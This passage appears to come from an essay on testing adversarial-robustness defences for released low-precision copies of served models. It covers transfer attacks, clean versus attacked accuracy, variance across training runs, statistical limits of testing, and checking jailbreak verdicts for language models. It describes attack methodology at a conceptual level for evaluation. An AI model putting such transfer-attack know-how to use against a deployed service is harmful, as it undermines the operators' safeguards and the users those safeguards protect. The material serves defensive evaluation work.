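Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. Rehman and Shafique also removed 70% of the weights from one of their networks. The resulting network had 24.0% accuracy under attack, the highest of the six versions they compared, but its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, about what random guessing would give with four classes. For a released copy, the tester should also report how often it agrees with the served model on clean inputs, because a defence could reduce transfer simply by making the copy a poor substitute for the served model.

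The simulated copy that the tester attacks should also match the software that people run. When Rehman and Shafique ran their eight-bit networks on a small Nvidia computer, the networks gave the same answers as in simulation on 95% to 98% of clean and attacked inputs. The runtime kept some operations at 32 bits, so an "eight-bit" release may mix precisions.

The tester should repeat the whole experiment with newly trained models. If three training runs give transfer success rates of 50%, 56% and 62%, the average is 56%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If a second defence varies as much, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about five points, so a five-point gain could easily be due to chance. Attacking more inputs would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between training runs. For language models, people should also check a sample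 of the replies, since automatic judges can give different verdicts on whether a jailbreak worked.

### What testing cannot settle

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so its designer must show that no attack can succeed. Testing a finite set of attacks cannot show this, even for a single attack method. If a method fails on all 1,000 inputs tested, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who sent 10,000 similar inputs might then get 30 through. This bound also doesn't apply to methods that no one has tried.

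Outside researchers usually can't obtain the served model. They can instead treat an open model with public 16-bit weights as the served one and make their own copies. This is a fair way to study a training method if they can afford to train the model, but they can't use it to check whether a particular company applied the method well.

The researchers could also send attacks made on a released copy to the company's service and count the successes. A failure would be hard to interpret, since a separate filter may have blocked the input before the model processed it. Without the weights, they couldn't run a direct attack for comparison, and they would have no undefended version of the service to test.

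The company can run the full protocol itself, but its staff may miss an attack that an outsider would think of, just as the designers of the 13 defences missed attacks. Publishing the hardened weights would let anyone test them, but it would also give attackers an exact copy of the target. The company could instead give chosen testers supervised access to the weights and publish a smaller model, trained in the same way, for everyone else to attack. Any attack that worked on the smaller model would be worth trying on the large one.
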